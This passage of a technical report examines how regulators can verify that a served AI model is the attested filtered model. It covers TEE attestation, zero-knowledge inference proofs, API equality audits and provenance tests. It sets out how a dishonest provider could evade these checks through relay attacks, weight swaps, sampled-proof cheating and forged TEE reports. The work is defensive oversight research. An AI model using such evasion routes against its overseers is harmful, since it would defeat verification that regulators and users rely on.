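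Atlas reduces the verifier's work by caching results for files and records it has already checked. In preliminary tests, caching and parallel processing cut verification time by up to half. Atlas can also resume from the last point it verified instead of repeating the whole chain. If a notice later reveals that a filter was faulty, the verifier has to discard the cached results for every model that depends on that filter, or the system will keep approving those models.

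Spoczynski and colleagues also propose saving effort by running full checks at critical stages and lighter ones in between. This is risky for a filtering claim, because the relearning experiments suggest that even a very short stage can restore much of what the filter removed. Lighter checks are safer for steps that don't change the weights, such as running a benchmark.

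## Proving which weights produced an answer

The chain of records for the filtered model F ends with d750, the hash of the deployed file. Even if every earlier record is sound, the public could still be getting answers from the unfiltered model U. How hard this is to rule out depends on whether people have the weights or see only the model's text.

### Weights that people can download

Weights are easy to check when the developer releases them. Anyone can download the model, hash it by the agreed method, and compare the result with the output hash in the last training record. If the result is d750, the file is F. The developer can't change a copy on someone else's disk, and the check needs no special hardware.

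The developer could still offer F to a regulator and U to everyone else under the same name. A downloader therefore has to hash their own copy, and a public log of the expected hash lets them confirm that everyone was promised the same file. Many people use a released model through a hosting company and never hold the file, so they are in the same position as users of a closed model.

### Two proofs about the same weights

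Suppose a developer gives users of a served model one zero-knowledge proof of the model's training and another of how it computed an answer. Balan and colleagues point out that the first proof shows only that an honestly trained model exists, and the second only that some model gives this answer to this question. The developer could therefore supply valid proofs of F's training and U's answer.

To close this gap, both proofs have to use the same commitment to the weights. The developer can't open that commitment to F in one proof and to U in the other.

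ZKAudit, a system that Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, present, joins the proofs in this way:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the examples.
3. The developer proves every update, starting from random weights or a public pretrained model, and publishes a commitment to the final weights.
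4. Later, someone asks for the result of a function of the data, the weights or both. The developer computes it and proves the result. This second proof also hashes the weights, which shows that they are the ones from step 3.

The function can compute the model's answer to a question, which links that answer to the training run. It can also test the training data. In a copyright audit, for example, the developer proves that no training image closely resembles a rights holder's image. A claim that the data was filtered would have much the same form, so ZKAudit could in principle link the filtered data to the training run and the training run to the answer.

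So far the method has been demonstrated only on small models. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters in its standard form, and a small film recommender. Proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds, though checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. They estimated that proving a whole fine-tuning run could cost as little as $282 with accuracy within 1% of normal. The copyright audit, on about a thousand images, cost $108. An audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456. The proofs hide the weights and data but reveal the model's architecture.

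### When the proofs use different arithmetic

ZKAudit can link its two proofs directly because it uses the same kind of whole-number arithmetic in both. Large language models normally train in floating point, which takes a great deal of computation to prove. According to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), simulating floating-point arithmetic could make a proof of inference more than 1,200 times slower. Designers therefore convert the model to whole numbers of limited size, usually in a way that suits one model and one proof system. The weights in the inference proof then differ from those in the training record, so the commitments don't match even when the developer is honest.

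The conversion needs its own record, like any other quantization. This is simple for public weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system in which a fixed program converts an ordinary checkpoint, and anyone with the checkpoint can recompute the commitment. For secret weights, the developer would have to prove the conversion or run it in a TEE. Balan and colleagues think an extra proof could connect existing systems but doubt it would be efficient.

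The provider also has to answer users with the converted model. Solberg found that, on a standard set of texts, the converted version of a 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. One different token can change the rest of the answer, so a provider who answers with the original model will often be unable to prove the answer with the converted one.

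### Answering from inside a trusted execution environment

A TEE avoids the conversion problem, because it runs the model in ordinary arithmetic and can hash the weights as they are. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a protocol for this. Applied to F, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The TEE starts from a published software image, and the chip measures the image.
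2. The software creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report that contains the image's measurement, the public key and the log entries for the model it expects to load.
3. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form. The software decrypts and hashes them inside protected memory, and stops if the hash isn't d750.
4. The user's software checks the report and encrypts the question with the public key.
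5. The TEE decrypts the question and runs the model. It returns the answer with a signed statement that contains the hashes of the weights, question and answer.

The key in the report prevents a relay attack, in which the provider runs F in a genuine TEE, shows the user its report, and passes the question to U on an ordinary server. Only the software in the attested TEE can decrypt a question encrypted with that key.

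As with training data, the software has to hash the copy of the weights that it uses, not a file on disk that the provider could replace afterwards.

### Signing every model call

A single answer may involve several models, especially when an AI agent plans a task and calls software tools. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a system for testing such agents under a regulator's supervision. For every model call, KNOX signs a hash of the weights, input and output, together with evidence from the GPU. PAL\*M's inference record contains similar information for a single model.

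This would help with routers and other mixed deployments. If F planned a task and U carried it out, the record would contain U's hash, which is not in F's lineage. A verifier would have to compare every hash in the record with an approved lineage, because KNOX assumes that the models come from trusted public sources.

A signature from the hardware takes about 4 milliseconds, so KNOX creates its own signing key inside the TEE, has the hardware certify it, and then uses it to sign each call in about 0.1 milliseconds. The weights need hashing only once per run. In tests with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, the whole system added less than 1% to the running time. That figure excludes the initial hash and the slowdown from using a TEE, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7%, citing earlier benchmarks. They exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine.

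### Attaching test results to the served model

Schnabl and colleagues designed their protocol mainly to show users that the model answering them is one an auditor has tested. The auditor loads encrypted test code and data into a TEE, and the developer loads encrypted weights, so neither sees the other's secrets. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, code and data. This statement goes into a transparency log. When the model answers a user, the signed statement for the answer includes the score.

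The same mechanism could attach a filtering claim to an answer. The log entry would then be the last record in F's lineage, and the serving software would reject any weights whose hash didn't match.

The protocol lets a developer quantize the model in a TEE, test the smaller version, and deploy the full one, on the grounds that the two behave similarly. The quantization attacks described earlier make this unsafe, so the test should use the deployed form. A filtering claim doesn't have this problem if F's records cover the deployed form.

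The prototype is expensive. It ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, inside the enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 |

Most of the overhead comes from running without a GPU, and the benchmarks cited for KNOX suggest that a TEE on a modern GPU avoids nearly all of it.

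### What existing services measure

Several companies already offer to run models in TEEs, mainly to keep customers' data private. A customer who wants privacy needs to know what the software does with their data, but may not care much which weights it loads.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, recommends that the program in the TEE be a general-purpose loader that contains no weights. The loader fetches encrypted weights from storage and proves its identity to a key server, which then releases the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that one such loader can serve many models. Its measurement is therefore the same whether it loads F or U. To identify the model, the loader would also have to hash the weights and add the hash to the signed report.

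Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a service that companies can buy, lists what the attestation measures: the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the software that runs the model, the container rules, and the GPU's firmware and driver. The weights aren't on the list. The software could still require the weights to match a particular hash, and customers could look for such a check because the code is public and they can rebuild it themselves. But they can't tell from the listed measurements alone whether they are using F or U.

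Other parts of the service would work well for a filtering claim. The report includes the encryption key, as in the steps above. The customer's software does not connect if the attestation fails. Every response comes with a certificate that a program can check.

At least one company, Tinfoil, seems to go further. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal survey, reports that Tinfoil's Modelwrap links the TEE's measurement to a commitment to the weights. A filtering claim needs this link, but a one-line description by a third party is weak evidence that Modelwrap provides it. Schnabl and colleagues also compare the openness of their own software to that of Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Inspecting the software identifies the weights only if the software contains them or fixes their hash.

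Measuring the weights wouldn't take much computing, because the server has to hash them only when it loads the model. Services that don't measure the weights probably don't because their customers haven't asked them to.

### How far zero-knowledge inference has come

A zero-knowledge proof of an answer doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer, but until recently it was far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitments. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

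Results from late 2026 are much better:

| System | Model | Work proved | Time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | A window of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | Yes |
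| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 parts of one computation | 21 minutes | No |

Sable and FlashProve each used one GPU. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices that chat services make between likely words. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. Sable is therefore best suited to an open model that someone else hosts, where users can't hash the file themselves.

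Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it, without revealing the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference.

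According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely one after the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but accepts some that weren't the model's first choice, so it may also accept text that U wrote and F merely finds plausible, for example on subjects where the two models hardly differ. The demonstration started from a third party's 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick. To trace its answers back to the original training, a verifier would need records of both that party's quantization and FlashProve's own conversion.

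FlashProve's commitment supports at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, removes this kind of limit and fixes the weights when the provider publishes the commitment, before proving any answers. It requires about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

Even the best of these systems multiply the compute needed for an answer by 40 or more, while a TEE adds a few per cent. For now, a provider could realistically use TEEs for every answer and zero-knowledge proofs only for spot checks.

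### Proving only a sample

Spot checks can work well if the provider must commit to all its answers before the verifier chooses which to check. If a provider sends 1% of requests to U and the verifier picks 299 answers at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one came from U. The provider can't prove an answer from U with F's weights unless F would have written the same text. At Sable's price, 299 proofs cost about $19.

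Sampling parts of a single answer is weaker. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide the computation of an answer into parts (163 for a 70-billion-parameter model). The provider commits to the intermediate results between all the parts, then proves the first part, the last part and three others chosen at random.

If U had computed the whole answer, almost any part would fail a check against F's weights. But a careful cheat would run F honestly for most of the computation and insert one false intermediate result that leads to the wording they want. If this makes only one part invalid, the sample has a 3 in 161 (1.9%) chance of including it. Lim and Yong don't claim that every answer can be faked with only one invalid part, but the small chance of detection is a reason to prove whole answers when the question is which model wrote them.

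The randomness used to choose the sample must also come from outside the provider. If it depends only on the provider's own commitments, the provider can keep changing a false result until the sample misses it. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

Even a complete proof identifies the model only by its commitment. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". The verifier still has to find that commitment in F's records.

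### Serving the attested weights to some users only

A signed statement or proof covers only the answer it comes with. A provider could serve F to the regulator and the few customers who ask for evidence, and serve U to everyone else without their noticing.

The most direct remedy is software that checks every connection automatically, as Cohere's does. If the developer also writes the app that most people use, outsiders need to be able to inspect the app, since it could skip the check. A verifier can also use ordinary accounts that the provider can't recognise. It can also compare the number of signed answers with the number of requests the provider handled, but this requires an honest count of requests, perhaps from billing records. KNOX's signed record doesn't solve this problem, because it reveals deletions within a run but not runs that never entered the TEE.

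If the developer openly reserves U for trusted users, the claim should specify which services use F, and the log should list the permitted hashes for each service. A user with an ordinary public account would expect d750, and any other hash would be a violation.

### Swapping the weights after the check

A hash taken when the model loads describes the weights at that moment. If the software can load new weights without restarting, U could later replace F while the signed statements still carry F's hash. KNOX, for example, hashes the weights once per run and reuses the result. The verifier therefore has to read the measured code and confirm that it computes a new hash whenever anything, including an adapter, changes the weights.

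Frequent attestation helps only if it includes the weights. Depending on the hardware, Cohere's software either sends a new random challenge each time it fetches the encryption key or accepts signed tokens that expire after a few minutes. Either method shows that the approved software is still running but would not reveal a weight swap that the software allows.

Full zero-knowledge proofs don't have this weakness, because each one shows that the committed weights produced a particular answer. With a TEE, the simplest safeguard is software that loads one set of weights at startup and cannot load another. To update the model, the provider would have to restart the TEE, which creates a new key and a new report for users to check.

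## Checking a model's identity and ancestry from outside

TEE reports and zero-knowledge proofs of answers need the developer's cooperation. Without that cooperation, a verifier can still send questions to the model's public API, and can examine the weights if the developer has released them. Some tests compare a service's answers with those of a known model, some recompute individual answers, and some check whether one model descends from another. All of these tests give statistical evidence, and none was designed to check a filtering claim.

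### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether an API's answers could have come from a reference copy of the model. Their test works as follows:

1. Send the same prompts to the API and to the reference copy, and collect several completions of each prompt from both.
2. For pairs of completions of the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same token.
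3. Compute D = average matches within the reference group + average matches within the API group − 2 × average matches between the groups.
4. Shuffle the completions between the groups many times and recompute D. If the real D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, conclude that the models differ.

Suppose two completions from the same group agree at 12 positions on average, but two from different groups agree at only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both groups came from the same model, D would be close to zero.

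In simulations with five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the test used 25 prompts and about ten completions per prompt. It detected quantized or watermarked versions with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that nine companies ran in summer 2024, each offering one of four Llama models. Eleven services gave answers that matched neither the full-precision nor the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

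Quantization, a watermark or a fault in the sampling code could each produce the same alarm, so this doesn't mean that a third of the services had swapped in another model's weights. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that affects outputs. Some differences were large, though. One company's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Later results were less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of auditing an API. Text classifiers, which recognise a model by its style, did no better than guessing at telling a model from its 8-bit version. The test by Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, except when the 8-bit version wrote only a fifth of the answers. Comparing token probabilities worked best, but many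 services don't reveal them.

All these comparisons require a trusted copy of the claimed model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method is reliable against a provider determined to avoid detection.

### Allowing for honest differences between providers

Providers set how random the answers are (the temperature), penalise repetition and add standing instructions, usually without documenting these choices. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish the effects of such choices from those of a swapped model. A provider's settings shift all the answers together, whereas a second model that handles a tenth of the requests produces a few answers that stand out.

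The auditor runs the claimed model on each returned answer and measures every token's surprisal, which is higher the less likely the model considered that token. The answer's score is

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If an answer's surprisal is 12 above the expected total and the standard deviation is 3, then z = 4. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores are centred on zero, which removes most of the shift that the answers share. The auditor then counts the answers whose z is still above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold, set beforehand by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

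An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. Mei and colleagues tested it on 26 honest services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the audit had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test setting.

In one of the other three combinations, the substitute was the previous Qwen release of the same size, which is probably the closest analogue in these tests to swapping the filtered model F for the unfiltered model U. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the audit had at most a 7% chance of detecting the substitution, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The same release from another provider was much easier to detect, so the result depends on more than the weights. The experiments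 did not test substitution rates above 25%. If every answer came from U, the temperature adjustment might remove part of the evidence.

### One-word answers

A cheaper method relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked models for a random number, colour, city and so on, using ten tasks in four languages. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. The frequencies of a model's answers form a fingerprint, which the auditor compares with one from a trusted deployment of the same model.

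Across 165 models, the auditor wrongly rejected genuine models and wrongly accepted impostors at the same rate, 7.3% (the equal error rate). With only eight of the 40 combinations of task and language, or about 120 questions, the equal error rate was 10.6%. The impostors were all the other models in the collection, most of them from different families, so F and U would probably be harder to tell apart.

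The fingerprints also hint at ancestry. Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from the same model typically are. But overall, the nearest fingerprint came from the same model family only 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. One Nvidia model that descends from Llama was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, which Bruckner attributes to heavy later training. The method cannot be used on models that always reason before answering, because it needs the model's immediate reply.

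### Re-running individual answers

A verifier who holds the weights can recompute an answer instead of comparing averages, but rounding noise makes an exact match unlikely, as it does when repeating a training run. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services with random sampling switched off, and no service's outputs exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

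*DiFR* describes how to allow for this noise. A language model gives every possible next token a score. In a common sampling method, the server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the random seed can generate the same numbers, so any remaining differences should come from rounding.

Suppose the highest total on the verifier's machine is 5.2, and the token the provider returned has a total of 5.1. The margin of 0.1 could easily be rounding noise. If the returned token had a total of 2.0, the margin of 3.2 would be hard to explain by rounding. The verifier caps extreme margins, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with honest runs on various chips. Because the answer already exists, the verifier can process all its tokens at once, which is faster than generating them.

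In tests on three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method separated 4-bit versions from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing some intermediate results in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Nobody has reported how many tokens are needed to distinguish F from a copy of F with a little extra training.

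The checker must hold the weights, the full prompt (including any hidden instructions), the sampling code and settings, and the seed. At temperature zero, sampling isn't random, so the checker doesn't need the seed, but the check then covers only answers generated at that setting. *DiFR* acknowledges that outsiders can use the method on open models but not closed ones. For a closed model, a regulator would need a copy of the weights on hardware that both sides trust. If the copy's hash is d750, the last hash in F's training records, the check ties the sampled answers to the attested run.

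In a second version, the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations with each answer. This method detected 4-bit versions from two tokens and needs no seed. It shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. The record is usually enough to deter a provider who wants to save money, because producing it requires running the full model. It is a weaker deterrent here, because saving on computation is not the main reason to serve U in place of F.

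### Testing descent from the weights

Other tests check whether two models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights of two models to test whether both were trained from the same random initialization.

The units in a layer could be in any order, but training leaves each one in its original position. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If they started independently, the pairing is random, so the probability of a given degree of agreement by chance (the p-value) can be calculated exactly, whatever data the developers used.

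Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. A second version of their test works across different architectures but does not give exact p-values. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were reused by Meta to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

For a filtering claim, this test is useful when someone finds weights whose hash is in no record and wants to know whether they came from F. It does not show everything the model learned from. Zhu and colleagues count a model distilled from another's outputs as independent, so the test would not reveal that U had been F's teacher.

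### Testing descent from the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model descends from another using only the suspect model's outputs and the supposed ancestor's training data in its original order. The test works because language models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and traces of the order survive later training.

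The verifier measures how likely a sample of the ancestor's training texts are under the suspect model, then checks whether texts from later in the ancestor's run tend to score higher. Since the developer shuffled the data at random, a model from an unrelated run should show no such correlation. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and correcting for this by subtracting an unrelated model's scores cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold.

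The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear with many queries. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million. The method can also work with a service that returns only text, by estimating the probabilities from its predictions.

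The test is harder when all the verifier has from the suspect model is text it has already written. One approach needs several hundred thousand tokens of that text. Another needs only a few hundred, but the verifier has to repeat the last part of the ancestor's training on reshuffled data. Most tests of this second approach used models with only 3 million parameters, and it stopped working after fine-tuning on as few as 1% of the number of documents used in pretraining.

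The query test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use. The model was supposedly trained on a corpus without duplicate documents, but its outputs fit the training order of the run that kept the duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Removing duplicates is a kind of filtering, so this case closely resembles a developer labeling U as F.

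The test could therefore help check a filtering claim. If F's attested record fixes the order of its training data, a verifier without access to the weights could query the public service to test whether the model behind it descends from that run. The developer needn't reveal the whole corpus. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only a part, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles.

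### What a match or a family link leaves open

The table shows what these tests would probably report in four situations.

| What the provider serves | Comparison or re-run with F's weights | Ancestry test against F |
|---|---|---|
| U, from its own random start and data order | A difference | No link |
| F after further training on virology | Perhaps a small difference | A link |
| F with undisclosed standing instructions | Perhaps a difference | A link |
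| F for most questions and U for biology | A difference mainly on biology questions | A link, unless the queries reach U |

Extra virology training and undisclosed instructions can produce the same audit results, but only the training makes the filtering claim false. In tests by Mei and colleagues, audits flagged a service that openly added its own instructions 79% of the time when answers were short and 99% of the time when they were long.

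Comparing a deployed model with reference weights works best for open models that someone else hosts, because the checker can download F and use it as the reference. For a closed model, the reference usually has to come from the developer. Comparing the public service with another of the developer's services can show only that the two match, and both could be running U.

A family link is poor evidence about later training because these tests are designed to detect ancestry even after further training. Zhu and colleagues still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after 750 billion further tokens, about 2,500 times the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in trying to restore filtered biology knowledge. Memorization tests on checkpoints have the same weakness. A family link can also mislead if the developer trained F and U from the same starting weights or in the same data order,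 as a careful comparison of the two might require.

It is less clear whether a small hazardous addition would show up in ordinary answers. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of code at a low learning rate. After only 42 updates, their test detected the change more than half the time, even with Wikipedia prompts unrelated to code. So a verifier who holds F's weights might well detect a short round of virology training without asking about viruses.

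But that experiment compared two models under identical settings. An audit of real services has to tolerate differences in temperature, instructions and software, and the more it tolerates, the more small changes it will miss. The choice of questions also matters. If 1% of an auditor's prompts concern biology and U answers only those, U writes two of 200 answers, fewer than the minimum of six unusual answers needed to trigger the alarm in the tests by Mei and colleagues. Asking mostly about biology would help, though refusals could hide the difference between F and U.

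### Using cheap tests to decide where to look

A defender of these tests could reply that they are useful even if they don't settle the question. They cost cents or dollars, need no special hardware, and could help a regulator decide which services to inspect fully.

This argument works well for open models with many hosts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 services run the wrong weights, and a test catches 69% of them and falsely accuses 1% of the rest. It would raise about 14 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so the regulator could inspect 24 services instead of 1,000. Repeating the test wouldn't remove every false alarm, because an honest provider whose unusual settings triggered one will probably still be using them the next day. The regulator should therefore ask about the provider's settings first, then request a TEE report or a proof for particular answers.

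The argument is weaker for closed models, where the regulator may have no reference. The verifier could collect one during an inspection by saving several hundred of F's answers while a TEE confirms that F is producing them. It could then compare these with answers from ordinary accounts in the following weeks. The methods of Gao and colleagues and of Bruckner both allow this, because they need only samples from a trusted deployment, not its weights. An unexplained change would justify another inspection. Each announced update would require new reference samples.

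A trigger is useful only if the verifier has the right to demand an inspection when it goes off. The verifier should also keep inspecting some services at random, because a service that doesn't set off a trigger may still be running a slightly retrained F.

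## Whom the verifier has to trust

A verifier who relies on evidence from an inspection has to trust whoever vouches for it. A TEE report on the filtered model F depends on the chip maker's signing keys, and a log of F's training records depends on whoever keeps the log. The verifier can choose designs that require trusting fewer parties, but most ways of linking the deployed weights to the training run still require trusting at least one.

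### What each link rests on

| Link | Evidence | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The verifier reruns the filter | Access to the whole committed corpus |
| Corpus | A TEE runs the filter | The chip maker's keys and design, whoever has physical control of the machine, and whoever reviewed the code |
| Training run | A TEE runs the training | The same, for both the processor and the GPU |
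| Training run | A signed record of every update | Nobody being able to imitate the recording program |
| Training run | Proofs of sampled steps and a network tap | Cryptographic assumptions, the size of the sample, and whoever controls the tap |
| Later stages | Any of these, for each stage | The same, plus every other company that ran a stage |
| Lineage record | Hashes in a transparency log | The hash function and the log's operator |
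| Serving | A TEE runs the model | The same as for training, plus a connection that really ends at that TEE |
| Serving | A zero-knowledge proof of the answer | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking software |
| Released weights | The user's own hash | The hash function |

The cryptographic assumptions are probably the least worrying things the verifier has to trust, since researchers have publicly attacked the standard hash functions for decades. The verifier also has to trust the people who reviewed the code, and they are easier to overlook.

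In PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that Intel's processor and TDX software and Nvidia's GPU work as described. The verifier gets the reference values from a trusted authority, such as Intel or Nvidia. The developer may control everything else on the host machine. In Atlas, Spoczynski and colleagues trust more parties, including the log's operator and verifiers, who must judge the evidence properly and publish a record of their evaluations. They also assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, a condition that is hard to meet in late 2026.

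A stolen signing key can do more damage than a dishonest log operator, because a copy of the log held elsewhere can expose a falsified entry. Someone who extracts a signing key from a chip can sign a report containing any hash. For example, the report could state that a server running the unfiltered model U had loaded F's deployed weights, whose hash is d750. The forged report would pass every check until somebody revoked the key.

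### When the developer owns the machines

Chip makers designed these TEEs mainly for customers who rent machines in the cloud and assumed nobody would tamper with the hardware. PAL\*M and Atlas also place physical attacks out of scope.

That is reasonable when an independent company runs the data centre and would lose its customers if it broke into its own servers. It is much less reasonable when the developer owns the data centre, because the verifier is then checking a claim made by the party with unlimited physical access. Google, which designs its own AI chips and trains on them in its own data centres, could be chip maker, host and developer at once.

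In 2025, researchers showed that anyone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could extract attestation keys, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs. In one demonstration, researchers forged an attestation report with meaningless measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that the same work broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the processor's TEE.

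Intel kept such attacks out of scope in its response, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no mitigations. The Ritual employee adds that a software update can't fix this weakness, so the affected processors will have it for as long as they are in use. AMD doesn't ignore every physical attack, though. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different flaw that was also outside its threat model.

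Two disclosures in 2026 made matters worse. In September, researchers demonstrated a physical attack on current Intel and AMD servers using a device that costs under $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The attacker must already control the server's software but needs only brief access to the hardware. On an up-to-date Intel system, the researchers could read and alter protected data, and a virtual machine under the attacker's control could pass as a trusted one.

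The other attack exploits a flaw in how AMD's protection starts up. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that whoever controls a server's host software and firmware can make a malicious virtual machine report the measurement of a harmless one. AMD's threat model includes this kind of attack. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December. The researchers tested one recent processor and consider two older generations potentially affected.

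A verifier can require patched firmware for future reports, but this doesn't help with a training run that finished on unpatched servers, since the developer is unlikely to repeat months of training for a better report. A log run by an independent operator gives partial protection if it records each statement on the day the TEE signs it. Someone who extracts a key in 2027 then can't use it to forge a convincing record of a 2026 run.

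### Showing where the machine is

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap: Where TEE Attestations Fall Short* that a TEE report gives the processor model, the firmware revision and the software that started, but no evidence of where the processor is. A developer could therefore obtain a valid report from a machine in a private laboratory. Flashbots, which develops tools for checking attestations, also concludes that the hosting provider has to be part of the trust model, and notes that confirming which provider hosts a machine is surprisingly hard.

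Intel's remedy is a Platform Ownership Endorsement, which *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The machine's identity also appears in its attestation reports, so the verifier can match them to the endorsement. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) supplements the chip maker's signature with one from the infrastructure owner, for example through a TPM. This scheme also checks the host's software but takes more work to integrate.

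Both schemes help when the developer rents its machines, because they depend on the data centre being a disinterested party that wouldn't risk its reputation. If the developer owns the machines, an ownership statement only confirms that the party the verifier doubts has them. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach also point out that, even with rented machines, a dishonest operator could move an endorsed machine elsewhere, and it would keep producing valid evidence until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory.

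When a model is served, an attacker may be able to divert a user to a different machine after the user has checked a genuine one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to ordinary encrypted connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this attack. It isn't clear whether the attack also works against the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, which encrypts each question with a key from the attestation report. A service that relies on attested TLS would need to rule out diversion before its users could be sure they were reaching F.

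### A valid report describes only the start

Even on sound hardware in a neutral data centre, the launch measurement shows only which code and data the TEE started with. A host that supplies a program's input can sometimes exploit a bug to change what the program does after launch, without affecting the launch measurement. If this happened to F's training program, the program could load unfiltered documents and still report the hash of the filtered corpus.

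Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *EXIA*, address this by attesting everything that enters the program:

1. A recorder starts inside the TEE. It has higher privileges than the program, so a compromised program can't alter its results.
2. The recorder adds each outside input to a running hash, in order, before the program receives it.
3. The verifier computes the same hash from the inputs that should have entered.
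4. If the two values differ, something unexpected entered, and the verifier rejects the result.

The extra work lengthened training by 0.47% for GPT-2 and by 0.4 to 5.9% for two small image classifiers, depending on the batch size. PAL\*M also hashes data as it arrives, but it has no separately protected recorder of this kind, so a bug in the training program could put the measurements at risk too.

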